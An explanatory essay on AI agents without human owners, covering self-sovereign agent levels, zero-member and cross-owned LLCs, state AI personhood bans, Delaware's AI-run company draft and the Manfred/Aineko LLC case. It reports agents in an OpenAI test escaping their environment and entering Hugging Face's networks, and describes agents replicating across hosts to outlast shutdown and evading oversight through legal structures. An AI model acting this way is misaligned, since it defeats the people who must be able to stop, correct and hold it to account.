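# AI agents without human owners as economic actors

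## What it means for an AI agent to have no owner

An ownerless AI agent is a software system that acts in the economy but that no person or human-owned organization directs or can enforce a claim on. Programs that trade or sell without a human approving each step have existed for decades, as have laws about things that lose their owners. The newer possibility is that a program could keep operating after losing its owner, earning money, paying for the computers it runs on, and keeping the rest.

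An AI agent here means a program, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools to pursue a goal over many steps. It browses the web, writes and runs code, or calls other software services. Nearly every such agent works for a principal, the person or organization on whose behalf it acts. A legal person is a human or an entity, such as a company, that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. The most flexible American kind of company is the limited liability company, or LLC. Its owners are called members, and its creditors can normally collect only from the company's own assets.

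Software can also control money without any company. Whoever holds a cryptocurrency wallet's private key, a secret number that authorizes spending, can spend what is in the wallet, and the network does not check whether the holder is human. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers keep in common. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) points out that once a smart contract is deployed, not even its author can recall it. Writers on these systems often say that agents "own" what is in their wallets. *The Agent Economy* (2026), for example, proposes a market in which agents with their own wallets act as sovereign participants capable of owning assets. A lawyer would distinguish control, the practical ability to use or move an asset, from title, the legally recognized right to it. Holding a private key gives control but is not proof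 of title.

### Three questions inside one word

The owner of a delivery van decides where it goes, keeps the profit from its deliveries and pays for any damage it causes. With an AI agent, these roles can fall to different people or to nobody, so it helps to ask separately who can direct or stop the agent, who has a right to its surplus (what is left after costs and debts), and who is responsible for its debts and harms.

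Ownership has always been divisible to some degree. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a bundle of rights, usually including the power to transfer, modify or destroy the thing owned. These rights can be separated, so a person may have the right to use land without the right to sell it. The owner is also the party others turn to when something goes wrong. That role is already uncertain for AI agents with known owners, because an owner can argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw the decision that caused a loss. If that argument succeeds, the owner keeps the gains from the agent while strangers bear the risk.

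*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) divides the direction of an agent between a principal, who holds a revocable mandate over it, and an owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. For example, a customer may hold the mandate while a vendor runs the machines. If the customer revokes the mandate, the agent loses its authority to act for the customer but can keep running until the vendor shuts it down. An agent may have no principal, but Dias Ferreira requires every form of agency to have an identifiable owner with an effective off switch, and he wants designers to rule out ownerless agents.

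His account does not cover who receives the money. In Hu and Fangting's account, the principal holds the owner keys, sets the objective and collects the surplus.

The power to stop an agent is weak evidence of ownership by itself. A cloud provider can switch off a customer's server, but that doesn't make it the owner of the business running on it. An owner can tell the agent what to do or collect what it earns, and can enforce either power.

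An agent is ownerless when no person or human-owned organization directs it or has an enforced claim on it. An unenforced claim doesn't count because it doesn't change who controls the agent. The definition also excludes liability. A court might order a developer to pay for the acts of an agent that the developer can no longer control, and the agent would still be ownerless.

An ownerless agent is self-owning when it also controls its assets and what it needs to operate, such as computing power, accounts and copies of the underlying model. An agent can be self-owning in this sense without anyone recognizing it as such, and self-ownership gives it no legal status.

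An AI-run company is a legal entity whose business decisions an AI makes, whether or not a person owns it. The term specifies who makes the day-to-day decisions but not who receives the surplus. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a kind of AI-run company called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which the law would require identifiable humans to own so that each of its acts could be traced to someone. A rogue agent is one that acts outside what its developer or operator authorized. It may have an owner on all three counts.

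An AI agent whose owner is hidden still has an owner. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan, 2026) deals mostly with AI that nobody can trace to an owner. It discusses a scenario from the economist Tyler Cowen in which a person programs an AI to do their bidding, renounces ownership and goes on enjoying its services tax-free. A tax office couldn't tell this agent from one whose developer has really given it up, but the former owner still benefits from it and may still instruct it. Any attempt to count ownerless agents from the outside will run into this problem, since an anonymous wallet looks the same in both cases.

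### The self-sovereign agent

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026), a paper by four computer scientists at the National University of Singapore and UC Berkeley, gives the most detailed operational description of an agent that could run without an owner. It defines a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without requiring ongoing human participation.

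An AI agent without an owner has four properties. Operational independence means it can use tools, run programs and deal with online services without real-time human oversight. Resource autonomy means it can acquire, manage and spend enough money, computing credits or paid services to keep running without a fixed human sponsor. Persistence means it can move, copy or restart itself on other infrastructure, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut it down. Adaptive capability means it can change its behavior, strategies or tools as its environment changes.

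Qu and colleagues treat self-sovereignty as a matter of degree and lay out four levels, each of which adds to the one below.

1. Tool-assisted agents can browse, write code and call services, but a sponsor supplies the accounts, the computing power and the means of payment. To end the agent, the sponsor stops the process or revokes its credentials.
2. Economically self-sustained agents hold and spend their own funds and earn at least as much as they cost to run. They still depend on a particular host or on an account that requires someone's identity, so a shutdown there disables the agent whatever its balance.
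3. Replication-persistent agents can rent new machines, transfer their keys, policies and memory to them and resume work. A line of copies survives if new ones start up faster than others take them down.
4. Fully self-sovereign agents can also revise their own strategies, tools and code, test the changes and deploy them. At this level no single administrative domain directs or controls the system, and its operation no longer depends on what its developer intends.

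The gap between the second level and the third is easy to underestimate. An agent with plenty of money that runs on a single rented server will still stop if the provider cancels the contract.

The four properties cover who directs an agent and how it survives, but not the other two questions, who profits and who pays for damage. Qu and colleagues discuss profit separately, describing three ways to arrange the wallets of an agent and its copies. With independent wallets, each copy keeps all it earns and the developer gets nothing. With a shared wallet, the developer benefits from the pooled earnings and can also cut the agents off by withdrawing the funds. With two wallets per agent, each copy keeps a private balance for its own costs and, above a threshold, passes a fraction of the excess to a wallet shared with the developer, as a kind of tax.

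That third arrangement shows why "self-sovereign" and "ownerless" mean different things. An agent could have all four properties, be impossible for its developer to stop, and still send the developer money every week. The developer would then be a residual claimant, the party that receives whatever is left over, but would not direct the agent. Qu and colleagues expect the shared and two-wallet arrangements to appear before independent wallets because they suit developers' interests. If they are right, the first self-sovereign agents will probably have a human beneficiary.

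Qu and colleagues call self-sovereign agents a near-term possibility and describe existing attempts as partial. In an April revision of their paper, they added that there is still limited evidence that agents can be economically autonomous for long periods.

### Serving a person who is gone

Qu and colleagues consider only agents that do not rewrite the top-level goal their developer set, such as long-term survival or steady revenue. They adopt this restriction to keep the risk analysis manageable, and they leave agents with changing goals as an open problem. But the restriction complicates the idea of an ownerless agent, because software that works toward what its developer wanted could still be considered the developer's agent, even if the developer has died or abandoned it.

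An agent that serves a vanished person's goal is ownerless, provided that nobody else has taken that person's place. The origin of the goal does not settle who directs the agent, who receives its surplus or who is liable for it, because those questions concern people who can act now. A dead developer cannot change the instructions, collect the profits or pay damages. People also use wills and trusts to make their wishes outlast them, but a trust has trustees whom a court can remove and, usually, beneficiaries who can sue. An agent whose developer has vanished may have neither. The scheme in Dias Ferreira supports the same conclusion, since it counts an agent as autonomous if nobody holds a revocable mandate over it, even if its goals originally came from outside.

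The proviso can fail if heirs find the keys or if the agent's goal benefits a living person, as when a father sets an agent to trade and send the proceeds to his daughter. She cannot direct the agent and may not know how it works, but because she receives the surplus, it has a claimant for as long as her payments are secure.

An agent that nobody monitors or corrects may also drift from its original goal. Hu and Fangting argue that this happens as new models replace the one it started with, its memory fills with its own dealings, and markets reward whatever keeps it funded, until the original goal no longer describes what it does. They call such agents feral, after domestic animals that have gone wild. Their paper is speculative design, written around an invented technical standard dated 2035, and its support for drift comes largely from one experiment with token-launching agents. Drift would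 make an orphaned agent harder to predict, but no more ownerless than it already was.

### Sovereign agents and rogue agents

The policy writer Dean Ball, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, uses a July 2026 incident at OpenAI to distinguish sovereignty from misbehavior. Agents being tested there exploited weaknesses in the company's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human knowing or approving. Ball considers these agents rogue but not sovereign, because the model's weights, the numbers that make up the neural network, stayed on OpenAI's computers throughout. The agents did not copy the weights or try to obtain replacement computing power, and as a last resort somebody could have cut the power.

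An agent can also be sovereign without being rogue, because sovereignty depends on who can stop the agent and who pays for it, not on whether it has breached its permissions. Ball reports meeting people, some of them well-resourced, who told him they intend to release self-sovereign agents. Such an agent would do what its developer authorized and still have no one in charge of it.

Ball says sovereign agents have no human "owner" in the sense that their weights are not stored in any single place where a person could unplug them. This test is too loose for economic purposes because it covers only the power to stop an agent. An agent spread over a dozen cloud providers could still take orders from someone or pay its profits to someone. Ball also expects such agents to answer partially to people by selling them services. An agent can do this without having an owner, because a customer who buys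 a report chooses its subject but gets no say over what the seller does next.

### Five cases

The table applies the three questions to arrangements that often share a label. The entries describe the usual case, and several depend on facts that differ between agents.

| Case | Who can direct or stop it? | Who has a right to the surplus? | Who answers for debts and harms? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
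| A company's trading bot | The company | The company | The company | Owned |
| An AI-run company with one human member | The AI decides day to day; the member can normally replace it or close the company | The member | The company, up to its assets; the member only in unusual cases | AI-run and owned |
| A wallet locked in secure hardware | Only the software can move the money; the machine's operator can cut the power | Whoever the code pays, if anyone | Probably the deployer or operator, if anyone can find them | Ownerless only if nobody instructs it or collects |
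| An agent whose owner has died | Nobody, unless the heirs obtain the keys | The heirs on paper; nobody in practice without the keys | The estate at first; later unclear | Ownerless while the heirs cannot enforce their claim |
| An escaped agent | Nobody directs it; hosts can remove the copies they find | The developer may claim title; nobody collects | The developer is the obvious target; the law is unsettled | Rogue and ownerless; self-owning if it also pays its own way |

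A proposal in Delaware takes the form in the second row, where an AI runs the company and a person owns it. Even if software makes every business decision, the company still has an owner as long as one member can collect the profits and change the arrangement.

An agent can have sole control of its wallet and still earn money for its deployer. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep code and secrets from the machine's own operator. Hu and Fangting explain that an agent can generate and seal its own keys inside a TEE, so that not even its deployer can extract them or sign in its place. But before the keys are sealed, the deployer can write code that pays each week's profit into a personal account. The deployer then enjoys the main benefit of ownership and can truthfully deny having control.

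An agent whose owner has died is the clearest case of legal title being separated from control. Hu and Fangting imagine heirs who have the death certificate, the will and a court order, but no address at which to serve them. The law may regard the heirs as owners while the agent goes on trading. If an agent on a blockchain runs out of money for transactions, it freezes, but it starts again if anyone tops up its wallet, even decades later.

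### Property and instruments in current law

Present law has no category for an agent that belongs to itself. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law article, says that under American law AI remains property, has no rights or duties, and so incurs no direct liability. A legal commentary on Mondaq similarly says that software controlling a wallet can manage assets but cannot own them, and that courts must attribute whatever it does to a person or a company. On this view, an agent that has escaped everyone's control is a thing without an owner. Fagan would let the first person to take control of an untraceable agent become its owner.

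English law takes the same position. According to the law firm Freshfields, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (final version, July 2026) rests on the premise that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot themselves be liable. Responsibility therefore has to fall on someone else. The Taskforce's statement is guidance and does not bind the courts (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

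Some American states have banned legal personhood for AI by statute. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* lists four: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, from late June 2026, listed Tennessee's bill as still pending and counted at least nine state legislatures that had introduced or enacted such measures. According to AI Frontiers, newer and more specific bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding corporate office, a restriction that could affect AI-run companies with human owners as well as agents without owners.

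Legal writers mostly treat the status of an agent with no accountable principal as an open question. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) outlines a registry that would refuse any agent set up to act on its own behalf. An agent detached from its principal would lose its authority once its credential expired. The paper leaves undecided whether the law should instead recognize such an agent as a person. The registry would work only where the other party to a deal checks credentials, and a cryptocurrency wallet can send or receive money without any.

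A company is already a legal person, so it needs no new legal status. An LLC can hold title to a wallet, rent servers and appear in court in its own name while an AI makes its decisions. This arrangement can produce an ownerless agent only if the company can continue to exist after its last member leaves.

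## Companies with no members, controlled by software

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argued in 2014 that American law already lets a person form an LLC, hand its decisions to a program and leave without a successor. This would leave a zero-member LLC, with no human inside it who could instruct the software or take the profits. He defends the argument in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) against critics who think he has misread the statutes.

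In Bayern's scheme, the company is the legal person, the program is one of its assets, and the company's own rules require it to do what the program decides. Bayern does not claim that the software itself can become a legal person, so state laws that deny personhood to AI do not obviously apply to the scheme. He also sets constitutional rights aside and claims only the basic capacities of a legal person.

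### From founder to empty company

Setting up a zero-member LLC takes four steps.

1. A founder files the formation papers with a state and becomes the company's only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement, the private contract that governs an LLC from the inside. Under this one, the company takes whatever actions the software determines.
3. The founder transfers to the company any machines and intellectual property that the software needs.
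4. The founder withdraws, and nobody replaces them.

The scheme works only if an LLC is a legal person, its operating agreement can bind it to a program's output, its last member can leave, and it continues to exist afterward. Nobody disputes that LLCs are legal persons or that they can own computers and code.

The more inventive part is the operating agreement, which can adopt the state or actions of any physical system as the acts of the company. Bayern, Burri and colleagues call this the "algorithm-agreement equivalence principle" in *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, a comparative study that appeared in print in 2017. The agreement might provide, for example, that the company has accepted an order whenever the program sends a signed confirmation. The program doesn't have to be intelligent. One of Bayern's examples is an online broker that resells file storage bought from larger providers.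 A court only has to be able to verify what the program did, much as it can verify a share price that a contract refers to.

The legal scholar Lauren Scholz has argued that contracts deferring to algorithms may be too indefinite to enforce. Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer contracts and that a worried drafter can make the agreement as specific as needed. Some legislatures have moved closer to Bayern's view. Vermont, for instance, lets one type of LLC use blockchain technology for its governance.

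A founder can leave with little legal trouble, because the founder writes the agreement and can include a right to withdraw. But leaving doesn't by itself make the company ownerless. Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, a departing member loses the right to take part in management but keeps an economic interest and can still receive distributions. The founder must give up that interest too if nobody is to have a claim on the company's surplus.

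### The time limit on having no members

Whether the company outlasts its last member depends on the dissolution rules of the state that chartered it.

| Statute | Default rule after the last member leaves | Can the operating agreement change the period? |
|---|---|---|
| Revised Uniform LLC Act | The company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members | Yes |
| New York | The company dissolves unless a successor joins within 180 days | Yes |
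| Delaware | The company dissolves unless a successor joins within 90 days | Yes |
| Minnesota | The company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members, counted only once a first member has joined | Yes, on Bayern's reading |
| Virginia | No default time limit for appointing a new member, on Bayern's reading | No limit to change |

The uniform act matters most because so many states have copied it. Its official comment treats the 90-day limit as a default rule, which applies only when the parties have not agreed otherwise. Only dissolution by a court or by the state is mandatory. On that reading, a founder could avoid the 90-day limit by writing 900 years into the agreement instead.

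New York's statute supports Bayern's argument less than the words "other period" suggest. Bayern and colleagues note that it allows 180 days or whatever other period the operating agreement sets, but that period is part of an exception for companies that are replacing a lost member. The company avoids dissolution if, within that time, the last member's legal representative agrees to continue it and agrees to the admission of a new member. A founder who set the period at 900 years would be turning a waiting period into a permanent condition. The statute sets no maximum, but a judge could reasonably question whether such a company is really waiting for a new member.

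Missing the deadline would dissolve the company, but it would continue to exist during a phase called winding up, in which it collects what others owe it, sells its assets, pays its debts and can still sue. Bayern points out that this phase can take years, that people who are not members can manage it, and that an agreement could hand the job to software. But the purpose of winding up is to close a business, and Bayern and colleagues ask how far a company in this phase could enter into new contracts. An agent that has to rent computers every month and find new customers needs new contracts constantly.

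### Scherer's objection

In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2019) and earlier blog posts, the lawyer Matthew Scherer argues that the zero-member form does not work. According to Bayern, Scherer relies mainly on how the statutes define an LLC. New York defines it as an unincorporated organization "of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. He also notes that the statutes assign management to members and managers, and takes New York's use of "him or her" for a manager as a sign that legislators expected humans to be in charge.

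Bayern responds well to objections based on the statutory definitions. New York's definition applies "unless the context otherwise requires", and the same statute describes companies that have no members for a time. The uniform act defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, which would cover a company with neither members nor managers. Companies have long managed other companies, whatever pronoun the statute uses. Several states also allow "shelf" LLCs, which a lawyer forms without members and keeps until a client needs one.

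These answers establish that an LLC can lack members temporarily. Bayern acknowledges that a shelf company differs from an operating business with no members, and he cites no court decision upholding a permanently memberless LLC controlled by software. This leaves Scherer's broader objection that judges would find the result absurd and refuse to allow it.

Bayern responds by asking when a judge would ever face the question. He imagines a robot whose company buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbors discover that a robot controls the company and sue. It isn't clear what legal wrong they have suffered. If the court dissolves the company, it must also decide whether the seller gets the house back and keeps the money. An online service run this way might have completed millions of transactions before anyone sued. Bayern thinks courts would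 hesitate to undo so many completed deals over a point of internal governance, especially since they once saw single-owner companies as a dubious loophole and later accepted them.

His example is persuasive about past transactions, but it doesn't show that the company could keep operating. A court could let every completed sale stand and still order the company to wind up. The state could ask for that order, and Bayern accepts that a memberless LLC would be as exposed to dissolution by the state as any other LLC. Some statutes can therefore plausibly be read to allow a zero-member LLC, but no court has endorsed that reading, and it is weakest where the statute describes the memberless period as time to find a successor.

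### Two companies that own each other

Cross-ownership avoids the time limit. The founder creates two LLCs, A and B, and gives each an operating agreement that defers to the software. A then admits B as a member, B admits A, and the founder withdraws from both. Each company is now the other's only member, so no rule about memberless companies applies.

Lynn LoPucki, a law professor at UCLA, wants to keep algorithms from controlling companies at all. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he calls Bayern's claim about zero-member LLCs questionable under both the New York statute and the uniform act. He nevertheless accepts that two LLCs that own each other, which he calls a "dyad", would satisfy the membership requirement in all or nearly all American jurisdictions. Scherer's position is less clear, though Bayern reads one of Scherer's blog posts as accepting that nothing obvious in the statutes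 would prevent such arrangements in practice.

Each company is entitled to the other's surplus, so no human ultimately receives the money. There are also no human members, who would be the people most likely to object. A court can dissolve a deadlocked LLC at a member's request, but the only members here are the two companies. Corporate law bars a subsidiary from voting shares in its own parent, a related arrangement that managers could use to entrench themselves. LLC statutes generally lack such a rule, and Bayern adds that neither company needs to vote anyway, because the agreements already settle everything.

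Corporations are harder to set up without humans, since most people assume they need a board of human directors. LoPucki noticed that Delaware's statute lets a corporation's charter provide otherwise. He tested this by forming BA 230 Corporation, whose charter replaces the board with a manager called BA 230 LLC. Delaware's Secretary of State granted the charter, which shows that the state would accept the filing, but a court could still reject the clause.

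A founder could also keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern describes an LLC whose members are 1,000 scattered strangers, each paid a small fee to join. Any new decision needs the approval of 990 of them, and 20 have promised in advance to vote no. The members have no realistic way to control the company, so if the operating agreement also gives them no distributions, the company is ownerless in practice.

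In Bayern's milder version, four supporters remain members and promise not to interfere unless all four agree. That company still has owners, because the four can agree to take the money. If only the founder remains a member, the software is even less independent, since a sole member can normally rewrite the agreement at any time.

### Why one state is enough

A company chartered in one permissive state can operate in the others. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state that chartered a company to questions about its internal governance, wherever it does business. If a Virginia LLC without members sued a customer in California, the California court would apply Virginia law to decide whether the company was properly constituted. Bayern therefore argues that if one state's courts accept his reading, other states would almost certainly recognize the resulting companies.

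The doctrine covers relations among a company, its managers and its members. It doesn't exempt the company from California's rules on taxes, licenses or consumer protection, or oblige a Californian bank to accept it as a customer. But LoPucki notes that Delaware's Supreme Court regards the doctrine as a constitutional requirement, and that the US Supreme Court has come close to the same view. Courts might therefore strike down a state's ban on software-controlled companies chartered elsewhere.

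Outside the United States, software faces a different obstacle. Bayern and colleagues looked for ways to house an autonomous system in German, Swiss and British entities, and found that the law requires most of them to have a human director or trustee, even where it allows them to have no owners.

German lawyers have debated the "no-man" GmbH, a limited company that has lost its only member, since 1915. This can happen by accident, for example when a sole owner dies and leaves the shares to the company itself. Most scholars accept that such a company can exist, but only for a transitional period before it dissolves. One traditional objection is that nobody is left to make decisions. Bayern and colleagues suggest that software could make them. But German law allows only natural persons to be directors, so the software could not formally direct the company.

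Swiss law does not let a corporation or limited company own all of itself, whether directly or through a subsidiary, so cross-ownership does not work there either. The more promising Swiss form is the foundation, a fund devoted to a purpose, which never has members. But it needs a board of trustees, which the authorities require to have at least three people, and a public authority supervises it permanently. A foundation could run software that provides a service to the public, but one that existed only to keep its own software running might be invalid because it would benefit nobody.

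In the United Kingdom, every company needs at least one human director, but a limited liability partnership has no board, and its members can be companies. Two corporate members could therefore adopt a program's decisions as the partnership's own. If the members are UK companies, each would still need a human director.

Bayern and colleagues also consider what happens if both members leave at the same moment. No provision dissolves the LLP automatically, and the penalty for carrying on with too few members falls on the remaining member, but here there would be none. A creditor could still ask a court to wind up the LLP. With no members to approve its accounts, it would also fall behind on its filings, and the registrar could eventually strike it off. Bayern and colleagues consider this version speculative and unstable.

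A human director may have no real control over a company. LoPucki describes an industry of nominee directors, who sign what a client tells them to sign and resign on request. The busiest have each held more than 4,000 directorships. Nominees who simply obey breach their legal duties, but the practice is common, and a program could send the instructions as easily as a person could. The European rules would therefore prevent a founder from creating a company with no humans in it, but the founder could still comply by appointing a nominee who follows a program's instructions.

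### LoPucki's case that nobody can ban them

Bayern thinks legislatures could abolish his scheme, but LoPucki thinks they can't. A business can incorporate anywhere, operate almost anywhere else and remain subject to the company law of the place that chartered it. Governments earn fees from charters and compete to sell them. These fees made up more than a quarter of Delaware's revenue in the mid-2000s. A state that imposed restrictions would lose charter business to one that didn't, and the restricted companies would carry on under the other state's law.

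He adds that software can exploit this competition better than people can, because it can copy itself. Suppose ten jurisdictions are considering a ban and each has a 90 percent chance of adopting one. An agent with a company in all ten would keep one of them on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance that at least one jurisdiction would not adopt the ban would be about 65 percent. They would not be fully independent, since governments copy each other and sign treaties.

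The history of ownership disclosure since 2018 is a partial test of LoPucki's theory. He thought a federal law requiring companies to disclose their real owners was politically hopeless, and cited an estimate that an earlier bill had a 1 percent chance of passing. But Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act at the start of 2021. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them, to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

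FinCEN then reversed most of this. Under an interim rule from March 2025, companies formed in the United States do not have to report their owners. Only companies formed abroad that register to do business in a state must report, and they need not list American owners. LoPucki was wrong that Congress would never act, but, as when he wrote, no federal ownership-reporting rule applies to an American LLC with no human owner.

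The state bans on AI personhood, and the bills to keep AI out of corporate office, don't fit LoPucki's prediction either. As of 19 November 2026, Delaware was considering a proposal to allow companies that an AI runs and a person owns (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*). LoPucki could answer that Idaho loses little from a ban and that his theory predicts Delaware's interest. The federal government is the more serious exception to his argument, because it can override the competition between states whenever it has the will.

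### Would they suit criminals?

LoPucki expects software-controlled companies to do best in crime, where their advantages over human-run businesses are greatest. The police cannot arrest a program or deter it with the threat of prison. Unless its designer has given it some equivalent of sympathy, it will consider options that even an unscrupulous person would reject. It can also form new companies and copy itself into them within hours, so closing one company may achieve little. A founder who has given up control may escape conviction for a later crime because prosecutors cannot prove intent.

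Controlling a company gives a program access to the legitimate economy. As LoPucki acknowledges, a program can already collect a ransom in cryptocurrency, but it can't easily rent an office, open a bank account or sue a supplier. A false human identity would require fraud and could be exposed at any time, whereas forming a company is lawful and cheap. Business people are used to companies changing their representatives, so the lack of a permanent human representative would not arouse suspicion.

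Bayern replies that a program gains little from a memberless company, because it can already do all of this with one willing human collaborator. If abuse occurs, he would regulate the abuse itself. Ordinary LLCs already hide the owners of expensive apartments in New York, and nobody concludes that the LLC statutes are absurd. LoPucki answers that the collaborator matters because a human can lose their nerve, give evidence or go to prison.

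LoPucki has the stronger argument on deterrence, because threats of prison work only on people. His claim that crime would be the main use of these companies is more speculative. He gives no example of a software-controlled company committing a crime, and many of the advantages he lists, such as speed and easy copying, would help a lawful business just as much.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay, in *Artificial intelligence and interspecific law* (*Science*, 2023), draw the opposite conclusion from the same flexibility in company law. They argue that AI systems that no human directs may soon enter the legal system as a new "species" of legal subject, and that the law is more prepared for this than many people believe. They think putting an AI inside a legal entity could reduce bad behavior by giving courts and victims a defined target for legal action. They also want researchers to build legal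 rules into agents and to train other AI systems to check compliance.

Having a defined target to sue is useful only if a court can reach its assets. A lawsuit might discipline a company that keeps its money in an American bank and wants to stay in business. It would have much less effect on a company that can move its funds to a private wallet and start again under another name the same day. Gervais and Nay's argument is more convincing for agents that need a lasting reputation, while LoPucki's is more convincing for agents that don't.

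### Where someone asks for a human name

Forming an LLC requires little information about people. Under the uniform act, the certificate lists basic details such as the company's name, its address and a registered agent to receive legal papers. The operating agreement stays private. Most states do not ask who the owners are, and Bayern observes that a promoter could name a member who doesn't exist.

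The requirements for a human come later, mainly from the tax authority and the bank. A company needs an employer identification number, or EIN, to hire staff and usually to open a bank account. Since May 2019 the Internal Revenue Service has required the "responsible party" on an EIN application, meaning whoever ultimately owns or controls the company, to be an individual with a personal taxpayer number. Government bodies are exempt.

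A founder following Bayern's steps could meet this requirement by applying before withdrawing. However, a company must tell the IRS within 60 days when its responsible party changes, and a zero-member LLC has no member to name. Failing to report does not dissolve the company, so it could continue to exist while violating the rule.

Under the Treasury's customer due diligence rule, a bank that takes on a company as a customer must normally identify every individual who owns 25 percent or more of it and one individual with significant responsibility for managing it. A company with no members could have no owners to report, but it would still need to name an individual who manages it, so it would have to hire someone for that role.

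LoPucki expects that employees and agents could open accounts, meet customers and appear in court on the company's behalf. But anyone who can sign for a bank account can also empty it, and the company would have no members to notice the theft or sue. The company could sue in its own name if its software hired a lawyer. Bayern suggests keeping a lawyer on retainer from the start, since a company that fails to answer a lawsuit loses by default.

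Enforcement of identity rules has often been poor. LoPucki describes an experiment in which a group including the researcher J.C. Sharman sent 7,462 requests for anonymous companies to 3,773 formation firms in 181 countries. Almost half of the firms did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for no identity documents at all. In an earlier test, Sharman obtained a Nevada corporation whose papers did not mention him, then opened an online account for it at one of the five largest American banks. The bank accepted a scan of a driver's license with an old address. Both tests predate the due diligence rule, which took effect in 2018, and Sharman had a real license, which a program would have to borrow or forge.

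### Manfred and Aineko LLC

An agent called Manfred became the best-known test of these rules in spring 2026. Its maker, the ClawBank project, says Manfred formed its own company, Aineko LLC, in Ohio. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes ClawBank's developer, Justice Conder, as saying that, to the company's knowledge, no AI agent had previously initiated and completed the legal formation of its own corporation. The article repeatedly marks this as a claim.

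*Manfred Has an EIN* (2026), a blog post by BlockEden.xyz, a company that sells blockchain services, describes the steps. Manfred applied for the EIN on the IRS's online portal and received it within seconds. It opened an insured business account in the LLC's name at a US bank, supplying the customer identification that federal law requires. It also set up a wallet for more than 30 cryptocurrencies and planned to begin trading by the end of May.

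Aineko LLC's ownership is unconfirmed, and public filings could confirm little beyond the company's existence and registration date. They would not show whether a person or a program filled in the forms, and most states would not require them to name the LLC's member.

The tax number is more informative than the registration. Manfred has no taxpayer number of its own, so a truthful application must have named a human as the responsible party. Under the bank's rules, the identification that BlockEden.xyz mentions should also include at least one individual who manages the company. If both forms were accurate, a person told the US government that they controlled Aineko.

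That person may be Conder. An unsourced post on rentierdigital.xyz says that he signed as the LLC's legal guarantor and would be responsible for its broken contracts and any harm it causes. This too is unconfirmed, and it is an odd description because a guarantee normally covers particular debts, not every wrong a company might commit. A guarantor also need not be a member, since someone can promise to pay a company's debts without having any right to its profits.

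Software that fills in company forms is no longer unusual. In late April 2026, the company-formation business doola announced a tool that lets an AI agent collect the details for a Wyoming LLC in conversation and pass them on for filing (doola, 2026). The human founder then follows a link and pays. ClawBank says Manfred also handled the tax and bank applications.

Bayern's scheme depends on the founder leaving and giving up any right to the money. ClawBank's boldest claim is about who completed the paperwork, but an agent could file every document and still work for whoever is listed as the member. If the member is Conder, or Fraction Software LLC, the Ohio company through which he built ClawBank, then Aineko is run by an AI but has an owner who can normally replace Manfred and keep the profits.

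## Delaware's plan for companies run by an AI and owned by a person

Delaware is considering a new kind of company that an AI agent would run and whose public certificate would have to name its owner. Ordinary company filings, by contrast, may never reveal who owns Aineko LLC. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), a draft dated 2 June 2026, calls the new entity an artificial intelligence company, or AIC, and would allow it only inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary testing program.

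The plan began with a 2025 resolution that gave the state's AI Commission until January 2026 to write legislation, according to the State of Delaware's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative*. A subcommittee of the commission proposed the text the following June. Spotlight Delaware (2026) reported that its principal drafter was John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger.

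### One member and one AI manager

An AIC has exactly one member, which can be an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC. The member puts in the starting capital and designates an AI agent as manager to run the company and conduct its business. If the company loses its agent, the member has 30 days to designate another and must run the business in the meantime.

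The testing program is narrower than the company form. Only entities organized under Delaware law can apply, and the draft's definition of an entity excludes individuals. A person who wanted an AIC during the pilot would first have to form a Delaware entity, such as an LLC, and apply through it.

An AIC is run by an AI, but its member has all the main powers of an owner. The member can retrain the agent, rewrite the company's statement of purpose and dissolve the company at any time. Only the member has a right to the profits, which it can withdraw as long as enough capital remains.

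Under the draft, only the member may bring a claim in the company's name, so an agent cheated by a supplier would have to ask the member to sue. People describing the plan tend to assign this power to the agent. Zeberkiewicz, for example, told Spotlight Delaware that agents could file and defend lawsuits. The member owes the company duties of loyalty and care, but since nobody else can sue for the company, it's hard to see who would enforce them unless a court appointed a receiver.

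The agent owns nothing, because the company holds title to the property. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, imagined the law making AI a legal person so that it could serve as a director or manager. Delaware's much narrower plan counts an AI agent as a "person" only where the text refers to the manager.

Liability often depends on what somebody knew or intended, which is hard to establish when software made the decision. The draft would have courts presume that the agent and the company know any fact that the agent possesses or can derive from its structure, abilities and training. Courts would also presume that the agent intended its acts and any consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would reasonably foresee. For example, an AIC that sold recalled goods would struggle to claim it didn't know about the recall if the notice was in its agent's records.

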